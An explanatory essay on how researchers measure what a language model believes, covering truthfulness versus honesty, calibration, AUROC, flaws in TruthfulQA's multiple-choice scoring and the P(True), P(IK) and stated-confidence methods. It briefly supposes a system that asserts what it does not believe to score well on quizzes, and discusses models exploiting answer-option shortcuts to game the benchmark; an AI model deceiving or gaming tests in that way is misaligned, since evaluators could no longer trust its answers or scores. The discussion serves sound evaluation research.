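# Truth, Confidence and Frequency in Measuring What a Language Model Believes

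## True, confident and frequent answers: what the words mean

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on one, and since people ask them factual questions, it matters whether the answers are true and whether the model, in any useful sense, believes them. Researchers can't observe a belief directly, but they can check an answer against the facts, read the probability the model assigns to it, or ask the same question fifty times and count how often the answer appears. These measures agree on most questions. They disagree on popular misconceptions, where a model may give the same false answer every time and with high confidence.

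### From probabilities to answers

A model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the text so far. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. Multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens gives the answer likelihood, which is the probability of those exact words after that question.

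A setting called temperature controls how the software picks each token. At temperature 1, it follows the model's probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the likelier tokens, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the likeliest one. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 70% and "No" 30%, then over a hundred runs it will answer "Yes" about 70 times at temperature 1, about 84 times at temperature 0.5, and every time at temperature 0. Answer frequency, meaning how often a model gives the same answer to the same question, therefore depends partly on a setting that has nothing to do with evidence. Counting answers also takes care, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) treats two answers as the same if each entails the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count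 as one answer.

The probabilities first come from pretraining, in which an automatic procedure adjusts the model until it gives high probability to a huge collection of writing. An answer's text frequency is how often it appears in that writing. Pretraining produces a base model, which developers then turn into an assistant through post-training, often with rewards based on human ratings. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining as density estimation, in which the base model approximates the distribution of its training text. Pretraining therefore teaches the model truths only to the extent that the text contains them.

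### Truthful, accurate, honest

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, counts an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting a false statement about the real world. Traditional beliefs are not exempt, so the astrological claim "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false. This is the strictest of the common definitions of truthfulness, but also the easiest to satisfy, because "I don't know" counts as truthful. A model that replies "No comment" to every question is perfectly truthful, although its accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly, is zero.

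*Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) distinguishes three properties. A truthful system says only what is true, an honest system says only what it believes, and an "undeluded" system believes only what is true. In a call for research proposals, Owain Evans illustrates the difference between honesty and truthfulness with a system that believes the Earth is flat. The system is honest but not truthful if it says the Earth is flat, and truthful but not honest if it says the Earth is round in order to do well on science quizzes.

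An examiner can test truthfulness with a good encyclopedia and no theory of machine belief. Testing honesty requires an independent way of finding out what the system believes. Without one, the examiner ends up marking answers right or wrong again. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) complain in *The MASK Benchmark* that many supposed tests of honesty measure accuracy instead.

Part of the trouble is that the word has a wider use too. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, make honesty an umbrella for five overlapping ideas:

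- truthfulness, which they take as giving factually accurate information;
- calibration, a match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies;
- self-knowledge, or knowing what one knows and predicting one's own behaviour;
- explainability, or revealing one's "thinking" completely and faithfully;
- non-deceptiveness, or not learning to lie.

The list is not meant as a precise taxonomy, and it is reasonable as a research programme, but it is too broad for the question of belief. A system could score well on the first two items while asserting things it does not believe, as the flat-Earther does when taking the quiz. The narrow sense, saying what one believes whether or not it is true, lets us identify such cases.

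### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is the probability that a model assigns to an answer being correct, or the probability it reports, which can differ. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) distinguishes three sources for this number: the likelihood of the answer itself, the probability of the word "True" when it follows the answer, and a figure that the model writes out, such as "61%". Answer likelihood can understate confidence in a claim because it is split among the different ways to phrase that claim. If a claim has twenty natural phrasings, each may be improbable even when the model gives almost no weight to any rival claim.

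Different measures of a model's confidence can disagree badly. Lin, Hilton and Evans tested three on arithmetic with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model: the confidence figure it wrote, the probability it gave to "True", and the likelihood of its answer. They had trained it to produce the first two on addition and subtraction. On questions with several right answers, the written figures missed the actual success rate by an average of 16.4 percentage points, and the answer likelihoods missed it by 33.7. On multiplication and division, the written figures did worse, missing by 19.0 points compared with 9.4 for the answer likelihoods. Both measures were of the same answers, so "the model's confidence" is ambiguous unless the measure is specified.

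Those misses are calibration errors. A model is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives confidence p, a fraction p are correct:

Pr(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

To estimate the error, a researcher sorts the answers by confidence, divides them into bins of equal size, measures the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages the gaps. Kalai and colleagues borrow an analogy from the statistician A. P. Dawid, who in 1982 applied the standard to weather forecasters. It should rain on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. A forecaster can meet this standard without helping anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated.

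Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with 80% confidence. Eighty answers are true, and the other twenty are false, all of them popular misconceptions. The calibration error is zero, because 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are true. But the confidence scores can't be used to tell which answers are false, because all 100 scores are the same. Someone who knew which questions touched on misconceptions could accept the eighty true answers and reject the twenty false ones.

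Statisticians call this kind of shortfall grouping loss. *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2024) splits the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), into calibration loss, grouping loss and an irreducible remainder. In the constructed case, the Brier score is 0.8 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.16, and calibration loss is zero. If the misconceptions form a group in which the model is always wrong, and the rest form a group in which it is always right, the remainder is also zero, so the whole 0.16 is grouping loss.

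Something similar happens with real models. Chen and colleagues asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and scored its confidence by how well its repeated answers agreed. Overall, the scores were close to the true success rates. But while they were satisfactory for Americans and French people, they were very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Birth dates are not misconceptions, so this shows only that good calibration on average can hide a group of questions on which the confidence scores are useless.

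### Ranking answers

A different statistic, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the example above, all 80 × 20 = 1,600 correct-incorrect pairs are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5.

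Calibration and AUROC can fail independently. A model that gave 52% to every true answer and 51% to every false one would have an AUROC of 1 but be poorly calibrated, because its 52% answers would always be right and its 51% answers always wrong. Kadavath and colleagues found a milder case when they trained a model to predict which questions it would answer correctly. When they trained it only on trivia, its predictions on arithmetic problems had an AUROC of 0.928 and a Brier score of 0.194 (lower is better). When they added arithmetic and other tasks to the training, the AUROC rose modestly to 0.987, while the Brier score fell to 0.042. The predictions were already in nearly the right order, so the extra training probably helped mostly by bringing the probabilities closer to the model's actual accuracy.

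AUROC is therefore the figure to use when judging how well a score catches errors. But it is an average over the test's questions. If misconceptions make up a small part of the test, a score can have a high AUROC and still rank a widespread falsehood above an obscure truth.

### Calibrated to what?

Calibration is a match between probabilities and outcomes, so it depends on which outcomes are used. Suppose that ten texts in the training data address whether cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, and that seven contain the claim that it does and three contain the claim that it doesn't. A perfect imitator of this text will answer "Yes" with probability 70%. That is the correct probability that the next such text will contain the claim, but it is far too high as a probability that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, since the claim is false by TruthfulQA's standard.

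The training objective pushes the model towards the 70%. Pretraining minimises the average negative log of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. If the model puts probability q on "Yes", its average loss on the ten texts is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.7. Using natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.61 at that point, but about 3.23 for a model that gives the false answer only 1%, so on this question the objective penalises the model for being right.

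Kalai and colleagues make the general argument by rescaling probabilities. If multiplying all the probabilities above some threshold by a common factor would reduce the loss, training has not finished, so a well-trained base model should show little miscalibration at that threshold. This is a weaker property than calibration at every level of confidence. In their argument, the outcome that the probabilities are compared with is the text. They also reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the outcome is the answer key. The base model is well calibrated there too, but the model is less so after reinforcement learning.

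The two targets can coincide because what most people write is usually right. For example, the knuckle question might be one of 100 questions on which seven texts in ten agree. If the majority view is correct on 70 of them, the imitator is calibrated to both the text and the facts, and its calibration doesn't reveal that the arthritis answer is among the 30 errors. A good calibration chart is therefore weak evidence that a model tracks truth and not just opinion. Kadavath and colleagues concede this about their own results, writing that their analysis "does not differentiate between 'the truth' and 'what humans say'".

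### Two kinds of falsehood

When asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 answered 14812, but the correct product is 152,643. In the TruthfulQA paper, Lin and colleagues attribute this kind of error to a failure to learn, because GPT-3 had not generalised reliably from the multiplication in its training data. The knuckle answer is instead an imitative falsehood, a false answer that a model is likely to give because it is common in the training text. A model may therefore produce it because training went well.

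The theory of the first kind of error is better developed. Kalai and colleagues prove that base models will make errors even when the training text contains none, and they relate the error rate for arbitrary facts to how often each fact appears. If 20% of the birthdays in the text occur there exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. They call errors copied from the text "garbage in, garbage out" and don't treat them formally, because they think the mechanism is self-evident.

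The two kinds of error should also need different remedies. Lin and colleagues expected larger models to make fewer errors like the multiplication ones and more imitative errors. Early models fit this prediction on TruthfulQA, but Ren and colleagues note that even larger models reversed the trend. Post-training may be one reason, since Kalai and colleagues credit it with reducing some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

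Asking a model the same question several times gives a rough clue to which kind of error it is making. When Kalai's group asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Farquhar and colleagues call such arbitrary errors confabulations and distinguish them from cases where a model is consistently wrong because it learned a misconception. But a model can also repeat faulty reasoning on every run without having copied it from anyone, and if an imitative falsehood has a probability of 70% and the truth has the other 30%, the model will answer correctly in about three runs in ten at temperature 1.

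### Which measurement shows belief?

Evans asks whether GPT-3 knows that the answer to a question is "Yes" if it can accurately predict that a scientist would answer "Yes" and a layperson "No". Even excellent probabilities for each speaker's answers would not settle this. Calibrated confidence would not settle it either, because a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person whose beliefs it does not share, as Lin and colleagues observe in their 2022 paper. *Truthful AI* suggests two conditions for ascribing a belief to a system: the ascription should help predict what the system does, and it should correspond to something in the underlying computation.

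In practice, researchers have used four views of what to measure. The first is that a model believes a statement if it rates it as probably true when shown it and asked, which is how Kadavath and colleagues interpret the probability of "True". The second is that a model believes the answer it gives every time, however it words it, when nothing in the prompt pushes it to answer differently. The third is that belief is a state inside the model, which a probe (a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input) might detect even when the output differs. The fourth and most demanding is that a state or answer counts as a belief only if it also fits with the model's other answers, stays the same when the wording changes, and affects what the model does next.

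## How multiple-choice scores mix truth with likelihood

Researchers often use TruthfulQA to measure whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and many use the multiple-choice version. The original form of that version calculates a score from the probability the model gives each listed answer, rather than having the model choose one. The score partly reflects which answers the model treats as true, but it also depends on the answers' length and wording and on how many of them mean the same thing.

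### The first results

Lin and colleagues published TruthfulQA in September 2021. They wrote all the questions themselves, in 38 categories that include health, law, finance and politics. They began with questions that some people would answer falsely and tested them on the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They discarded the questions that it consistently answered correctly, which left 437, and then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model first.

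In the main test, each model wrote a full-sentence answer at temperature 0 and people judged it. The largest GPT-3 did best when given a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, and was truthful on 58% of the questions. A person who answered 250 of them, with internet access and a suggested two minutes per question, was truthful on 94%. The gap was wider for answers that were both truthful and informative, which the model gave 21% of the time and the person 87%. More than half of the model's truthful answers were therefore uninformative.

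Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones in the same family. Lin and colleagues report that the largest model in GPT-Neo/J, an open family similar to GPT-3, was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

### Imitation or odd phrasing

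Lin's group had expected imitation to cause this decline, but the way they built the test allows a more mundane explanation. They removed questions that the largest GPT-3 answered correctly, which lowers that model's score, and they did not do this for any other model. The remaining questions might also have had some quirk of syntax that led large models to answer incorrectly.

Three pieces of evidence count against this. First, GPT-Neo/J was not used in the filtering, yet its larger versions also did worse. Second, Lin and colleagues made a control for each question by changing one to three words, which kept its form but turned it into ordinary trivia or common sense. On these controls, truthfulness rose with size in every model family. Third, they paraphrased the original questions. Scores hardly changed, and the largest GPT-3 and GPT-Neo/J models still did worse than smaller models in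 the same families.

Odd syntax is therefore an unlikely cause of most of the errors. Lin's group accept that weaknesses to do with meaning are harder to rule out. A model might, for example, favour dramatic answers to any question about what happens if you do something. It would then fail the mirror question and all its paraphrases, even if the superstition were rare in its training text, and do well on a control question whose true answer is dramatic. Counting how often each false answer appears in the training text would test imitation more directly, but neither the controls nor the paraphrases provide that count.

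### How the original scoring works

Each question comes with a set of true reference answers and a set of false ones. The multiple-choice score uses them as follows:

1. The software gives the model a standard prompt and the question, followed by one reference answer.
2. It records the answer likelihood.
3. It repeats this for every other reference answer. The model never sees two of them together.
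4. For the score called MC1, which uses one true answer and several false ones, the model gets the question right if the true answer has the highest likelihood.
5. For MC2, which can use several true answers, the software divides the total likelihood of the true answers by the total for all the answers.

In symbols, where P(a | q) is the likelihood of answer a after question q:

MC2 = Σ P(true answers | q) / [Σ P(true answers | q) + Σ P(false answers | q)]

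Suppose a question has two true answers, with likelihoods of 0.02 and 0.01, and two false ones, with likelihoods of 0.05 and 0.02. MC2 is 0.03 / 0.10 = 0.30. Under MC1 the model gets the question wrong, because the 0.05 answer is more likely than either true one. If an editor adds a paraphrase of the more likely false answer, also with a likelihood of 0.05, MC2 falls to 0.03 / 0.15 = 0.20, although the model has not changed. If the editor had instead added a paraphrase of a true answer with the same likelihood of 0.05, MC2 would have risen to 0.08 / 0.15, or about 0.53.

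The reference sets contain many such paraphrases. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, explain that the reference answers were originally meant to help judges mark what models wrote, so the set had to cover many ways of saying the same thing. This is sensible for marking, but it makes MC2 depend on how many versions of each claim the editors happened to write.

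Likelihood scores can also differ from what a model would generate. In the example, the four listed answers have a total probability of 0.10, so the model would write something else 90% of the time. Suppose instead that the true answer has ten wordings, each with probability 0.03, while the misconception has one stock phrase with probability 0.10. At temperature 1, the model would give the true answer three times as often as the false one. But it would fail the question on MC1, and if the editors had listed two of the ten true wordings, its MC2 score would be 0.06 / 0.16, or about 0.38.

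### Wording and length

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. A surface form is a string of words, and all the strings that express one idea compete for the same limited probability. In their leading example, a man wants to submerge himself in water, and the options include "Whirlpool bath" and "Puddle". The bath is the sensible choice, but a model that correctly favors a bath will put most of its probability on "Bathtub", which isn't on the list. Wording can affect the score more than the idea does. GPT-3 rates "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

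A small change of detail can also have a large effect. As continuations of "The bar closed because", GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20. With natural logarithms, the first is about 55 times as likely as the second. Holtzman and colleagues then put the time first and measured the probability that the bar closed. The log probability was about −12 for both times. The two times explained the closure equally well, and the earlier difference came from measuring the probability of two different strings.

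Length also distorts raw likelihood scores, because each extra token multiplies the likelihood by a number below 1. If every token has probability 0.5, a four-token answer has a likelihood of about 0.063 and an eight-token answer about 0.004. True answers to questions about misconceptions often need a qualification, and the extra words lower their scores. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) found that true answers in a later version of TruthfulQA tend to be longer and to contain more negation and hedging.

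The usual remedy is to average the log probability over the tokens, which gives the four-token and eight-token answers equal scores. Holtzman and colleagues instead propose a score based on pointwise mutual information (PMI). It divides an answer's likelihood after the question by its likelihood after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:". Suppose "Whirlpool bath" has probability 0.001 after the question and 0.00001 after the neutral phrase, while "Puddle" has 0.002 and 0.001. "Puddle" has the higher raw likelihood, but "Whirlpool bath" has the higher PMI score because its ratio is 100 and that of "Puddle" is 2.

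The choice of rule can change a model's accuracy a great deal. These are the results of Holtzman's group for the largest GPT-3 on three sets of multiple-choice questions, with the same model and the same questions in each row:

| Question set | Raw likelihood | Average per token | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
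| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |

The best rule is different in each row. PMI did best on most of the datasets tested, but no single correction recovers what the model "really" believes.

Correcting for wording would not remove the preference for popular falsehoods either. "Seven years of bad luck" is rare after most questions and common after one about a broken mirror, so its PMI score should be high. (The "surprisingly likely" score, which is meant to recover truths that most people miss, relies on a similar comparison.) Semantic entropy avoids competition between paraphrases by grouping answers by meaning, but if the misconception is the model's usual answer, grouping only makes that clearer. Holtzman's group acknowledge that language models learn what people are likely to write, and a ratio of two such probabilities has the same bias.

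### Showing the model the options

The lettered format avoids surface form competition in another way. The prompt contains the question and all the options, labelled (A), (B) and so on, and the software compares the probabilities of the letters. Each option is represented by a single token, whatever its length or wording. Kadavath and colleagues used this format to test Anthropic models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. The large models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA, and performance did not decline with size.

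They consider it crucial that the model sees the options first. Otherwise "Washington" would compete with "George Washington, the first US president", and they would not expect calibrated probabilities. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when this competition can change a result. If the total probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two, the winner would stay the same even if the runner-up received all of it. With the bath at 0.55 and the puddle at 0.35, only 0.10 is left over, so the puddle can reach 0.45 at most. The worked example for MC2 fails this test, since 0.90 lies outside the list and the top two options are 0.03 apart.

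Wiegreffe and colleagues found that lettered options, together with one solved example, brought the probability on the listed answers close to 100% for all six models they tested, but this didn't always improve accuracy. Two models that had only been pretrained, OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, did best when given only the question. Two others, which had also had instruction tuning, a kind of post-training on following requests, did well only when given the options. The tests covered science, common sense and exam questions, not misconceptions, but they show that the format can help one model and harm another. Kadavath's result therefore doesn't mean that lettered options simply give a cleaner measurement of the same quantity.

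The two formats also lead to different predictions. After a bare question about cracked knuckles, a model that imitates human writing well will often predict "arthritis". Text with a lettered list of options is more likely to come from an exam or a quiz, where the letter that follows is usually the correct answer. A model could therefore predict the misconception in the first case and the truth in the second with the same knowledge. This would explain why performance didn't decline with size in Kadavath's tests, but those tests don't prove it, because they differed from Lin's in both models and format.

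The probability a model gives a lettered answer also depends on the other options. A model may give (B) a probability of 90% because (B) is true, or because (A) and (C) are even less plausible. To examine this, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above" in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. Accuracy fell sharply, and calibration on that option became much worse, because even the largest model was strongly biased against choosing it. They then removed the rival options by showing one proposed answer at a time and reading the probability of "True".

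Choosing an answer is also easier than producing one. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, compared the two on hard mathematics problems. They marked Qwen2.5-7B's answers in several ways and measured how well each method agreed with a reliable automatic check, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Multiple choice scored 0.26, and 85% of its errors came from crediting the model with problems it couldn't solve unaided. When the model wrote its own answer and a second, small model compared it with the correct one, agreement was 0.97. These were mathematics problems rather than questions about folklore, but a chatbot asked about knuckles also has to produce an answer without a list of options.

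### Getting the answer without the question

Extra false paraphrases lower a model's MC2 score, but they began to help on MC1 once testers showed all the options together, because two options that mean the same can't both be the one correct answer. *Gaming TruthfulQA*, a post by the researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025), gives the example of a question about what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about. One option is "smoking weed" and another is "smoking marijuana", so a test-taker can cross out both without having heard of the song. A test-taker can also pick the odd one out. If five options describe a disaster and one says that nothing happens, that one is usually right.

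Turner checked 256 questions by hand and estimated that a simple procedure combining the two tricks could get 79.6% of them right, compared with 22.4% for random guessing. He later noted that a labelling mistake had probably made the estimate slightly too high. His automated version, which used Gemini 1.5 Pro and was given the options but not the question, scored 66.6%. GPT-4 had scored 60% when it came out.

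Evans and colleagues, who had seen a draft of Turner's post, replied in January 2025 with a binary version of the test, which pairs one true answer with one false one. They chose the false answer to express the misconception in question and, where possible, to match the true answer in format and length. Models performed very similarly on the two versions, though nearly all of them scored higher on the binary one. Evans's group argue that if the extra options had contained useful hints, capable models would have done better with them. They conclude that models had not been exploiting the flaw much, but they recommend the new version because future models might.

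The second part of that argument is weaker than it looks, because guessing between two options succeeds half the time. A model that knows the answer to 60% of the questions and guesses the rest will score 80% on the binary version and about 69% on the old one. If shortcuts raised its success rate when guessing on the old version from 22% to 44%, it would score about 78% there, still below its binary score. Comparing raw scores would therefore miss a fair amount of shortcut use. The close agreement between the two versions is better evidence, though it could also arise if most models used shortcuts to a similar extent.

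The answers in the binary version also contain hints about which one is true. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the answer pairs from half the questions. It then picked the true answer in 83% of the remaining pairs without seeing any of the questions. Some of this may be knowledge, since anyone can judge the claim that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis without reading the question. Chandak and colleagues also point out that a model that can use such a shortcut won't necessarily do so when it sees the question.

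Namjoo and colleagues removed knowledge from the experiment. Their classifier received only six numbers about the style of each answer:

- whether it opens with a negation, and how many negations it contains;
- how much it hedges;
- how many words it has, their average length and how varied they are.

It told true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Without the count of negations, accuracy fell to 62.5%. According to the paper, this link between negation and truth is only partly a defect, because "no" is often the right reply to a question about a misconception. But a model that habitually contradicts the questioner would get a good score whether or not it knew anything about the subject.

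Namjoo's group also wrote 131 new questions on the same topics with the styles swapped, making the false answer long, hedged and negative and the true one a bare assertion. The style classifier got every one wrong. They then trained nine more classifiers on TruthfulQA, using the numerical representations that existing language models produce for each answer. One based on Llama-3.2-3B was right on only 26.7% of the swapped questions, so it had learned a good deal about style. Training it on a subset of 476 pairs that excluded those whose style most revealed the answer raised this to 45.0%, which is still below chance.

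### Knowledge and "truthful orientation"

The decline with size has since reversed. Evans and colleagues report that the highest-scoring models are now often the most capable, and that even among recent base models, larger ones seem to score better. They are less sure whether this holds when base models write their own answers or take the binary version.

The result for base models fits poorly with the simplest account of imitative falsehoods, under which larger models should repeat more misconceptions. Larger models may be better at recognising that a prompt full of accurate trivia should be followed by another accurate answer. Newer training text may also contain more corrections of these myths, or even the test itself. Both explanations are compatible with imitation if the model is imitating a better-informed writer.

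Evans's group explain current scores by dividing performance into background knowledge and "truthful orientation". To answer that broken mirrors don't bring bad luck, a model needs both that knowledge and a disposition to give the true answer when the superstition would be a natural continuation. They infer that post-training improves this disposition, because base models score substantially lower on TruthfulQA than chat models that do equally well on tests such as MMLU.

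This is reasonable evidence that post-training matters, but it doesn't isolate orientation. MMLU measures what a model knows about academic and professional subjects, which may differ from what it knows about folklore. Wiegreffe's results for instruction-tuned models suggest that post-training also makes models better at handling lists of options. And Evans and colleagues acknowledge that developers may target TruthfulQA, or questions inspired by it, during post-training. A model could then learn the approved answers to a few hundred myths without becoming more inclined to tell the truth about others.

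A single score can't separate what a model knows from its tendency to state it. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model scores a point only if it knows the truth and also chooses to state it. A model that knows 90% of the answers and states 70% of what it knows will score 63%, the same as one that knows 70% and states 90%. Evans's group notes that if every developer achieved strong truthful orientation, most of the remaining differences would come from capability. Turner's post cites an analysis in which MC1 scores already correlated at 0.81 with a general measure of capability.

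The early GPT-3 results illustrate why the later distinction between avoiding falsehoods and supplying truths is still useful. Lin and colleagues found that changing the prompt had a large effect on how often the largest GPT-3 was truthful, but not on how often it was both truthful and informative. The prompts that made it more truthful must therefore have done so mainly by making it less informative. They led the model to assert fewer falsehoods without enabling it to supply many more truths.

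### How far the test still discriminates

On the binary version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model Evans and colleagues tested, was probably close to human performance, although nobody had measured a human baseline for that format. Other models, including all the open ones, had room to improve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the leading models of 2026 probably have little room left to improve.

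Namjoo and colleagues note that the best TruthfulQA score on the llm-stats leaderboard in May 2026 was 66.9%, slightly below their style classifier's score. That score came from Granite 3.3 8B Instruct, a small model, so it is weak evidence about the most capable systems. The comparison with the classifier is also inexact, because the leaderboard scores answers to questions that the classifier was never given.

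TruthfulQA still separates weaker models. Namjoo's group ranked 14 open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, on the full binary set and on their cleaned subset. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.915, where 1 means an identical order, so removing most of the stylistic hints left the order largely intact. For random subsets of the same size, the correlation averaged 0.961.

Near the top of the scale, errors in the test become a problem. When Lin and colleagues asked an outside researcher to pick the true answer for 100 of the questions, the researcher disagreed with them on 7%, though Lin and colleagues suspected some of these were the researcher's mistakes. Some answers have also become outdated. TurnTrout counted 19 questions among 256 that depend on an unstated date, such as which pandemic was the most recent. If one model scores 94% and another 96%, the difference may come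 from a few disputed or outdated answers.

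## The view that a model believes what it rates as probably true

To find out whether someone believes that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, we usually ask them whether it does, rather than estimate how likely they are to say that sentence. Under the first view of belief, researchers use the same method with a language model. They show it a claim, ask whether the claim is true, and take its confidence in "true" as the strength of its belief.

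### The case for asking directly

People believe claims, but an answer likelihood is the probability of a particular string of words. Lin and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on stated confidence, give the example of someone who says a vaccine is likely to be effective, and whose confidence is in the vaccine rather than the word "vaccine". In principle, a researcher could add up the likelihoods of all the ways to phrase a claim, but a complex claim has a vast number of paraphrases, and it is hard to say where the set ends. Researchers can avoid this sum by having the model rate the claim as true or false.

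Asking a model whether a claim is true also separates endorsing the claim from repeating it. When continuing a story about a broken mirror, a model can give a high probability to "seven years of bad luck" because such stories often mention it, even if the model would answer "false" when asked about the superstition. Researchers can also ask about claims the model would never make unprompted. Because each claim gets its own score, the model can reject every answer on a list, which the lettered format doesn't allow unless the list includes "none of the above".

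One objection is that the model may produce its verdict by imitation, like any other text. The view therefore needs evidence that these verdicts carry information about whether claims are correct.

### P(True)

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues gave language models a question, such as who was the first president of the United States, and a proposed answer, such as George Washington. They then asked whether the proposed answer was (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability that the model gives to "(A)".

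They first tried this on answers that people had written. For each multiple-choice question in BIG Bench, a large public collection of tests, they showed the model the correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer, each in a separate prompt. Their largest model was well calibrated except at the extremes, where it was overconfident.

Judging its own answers was harder for the model. Without solved examples in the prompt, its scores were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models. Kadavath's group suggest that a model's own answers may lie near its boundary between valid and invalid, or that the model may be overconfident about them. Solved examples improved calibration more than AUROC. With these examples, the answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall,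 and this advantage grew with model size.

These results support the view in one respect. At temperature 1, a model can give a wrong answer and then rate it as probably false. If every answer it gave counted as its belief, it would believe on one run that Monroe was the third president and on the next that Jefferson was. P(True) offers a way to identify which of these answers the model endorses.

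Kadavath and colleagues improved the scores further by showing the model five of its own answers before asking it to judge one of them. In their example, the model is asked who the third president was, sees the answers James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson (twice), John Adams and George Washington, and has to judge whether Monroe is correct. This helped significantly on tasks with short answers, but less on programming and mathematical word problems.

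The list could help by giving the model alternatives to compare and by revealing which answer the model gives most often. If a score rises because an answer appears several times, it partly measures answer frequency. On a question about a popular misconception, all five answers might be the same falsehood. The version without the list is therefore a purer test of this view, even though it is less accurate.

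### P(IK)

A model could also estimate whether it will get a question right before it sees any proposed answer. Kadavath and colleagues call this probability P(IK), for "I know", and had to train their models to produce it:

1. The model answers each question 30 times at temperature 1.
2. Software marks the answers. If 20 are right and 10 are wrong, the question enters the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know".
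3. Training adds an output to the model that predicts the label from the question alone, and adjusts the rest of the model too.

The target is the model's success rate, which isn't quite the same as knowledge. Kadavath's group credit Evans with a good counterexample. A model that picks at random when asked to name a composite number from 1 to 100 will succeed about three times in four, because 74 of those numbers are composite.

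After the largest model was trained on trivia questions, its P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia but only 0.606 on predicting the last word of a passage. Including that task in the training raised the second figure to 0.853. P(IK) also rose when the prompt contained relevant information. For an obscure question about which state set up a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included an article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. Misleading hints for mathematical problems also raised the scores, though less than good hints did.

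A high P(IK) might only mean that a question is easy for everyone. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues took two models, A and B, with the same architecture and 12 billion parameters each, but with different pretraining text. They trained each to predict its own success, and then compared the scores on questions that only one of them had answered correctly:

| | 650 questions only A got right | 826 questions only B got right |
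|---|---|---|
| Average P(IK) from A | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| Average P(IK) from B | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Each model gave higher P(IK) scores to the questions it could answer itself. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, A and B should both have given higher scores to the same questions, so P(IK) contains some information about the particular model. But the differences are only about six percentage points.

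In a second test, they trained both models to predict A's successes, and then B's. The AUROC for A's successes was 0.863 for both models. For B's successes, it was 0.872 when B made the predictions and 0.846 when A did. Each model could therefore predict the other's successes almost as well as the other could, which suggests that P(IK) is mostly a judgement about questions. The model also learned P(IK) from an answer key, as a prediction of whether its answers would be marked correct, so P(IK) is weaker evidence than P(True) of whether the model accepts a particular claim.

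### Stated confidence

The most direct method is to have the model write down how confident it is. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to do this on about 10,000 arithmetic examples, labeling each answer with GPT-3's success rate on that type of problem. These labels were crude, since "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low confidence label if GPT-3 usually failed at two-digit multiplication.

On questions with several right answers, the written figures had a Brier score of 0.220, better than the 0.341 of a baseline that gave the same probability every time. On multiplication and division, they scored 0.155, no better than the baseline's 0.153. The probability of "True" showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.337 on the first set, barely better than the baseline, and 0.117 on the second.

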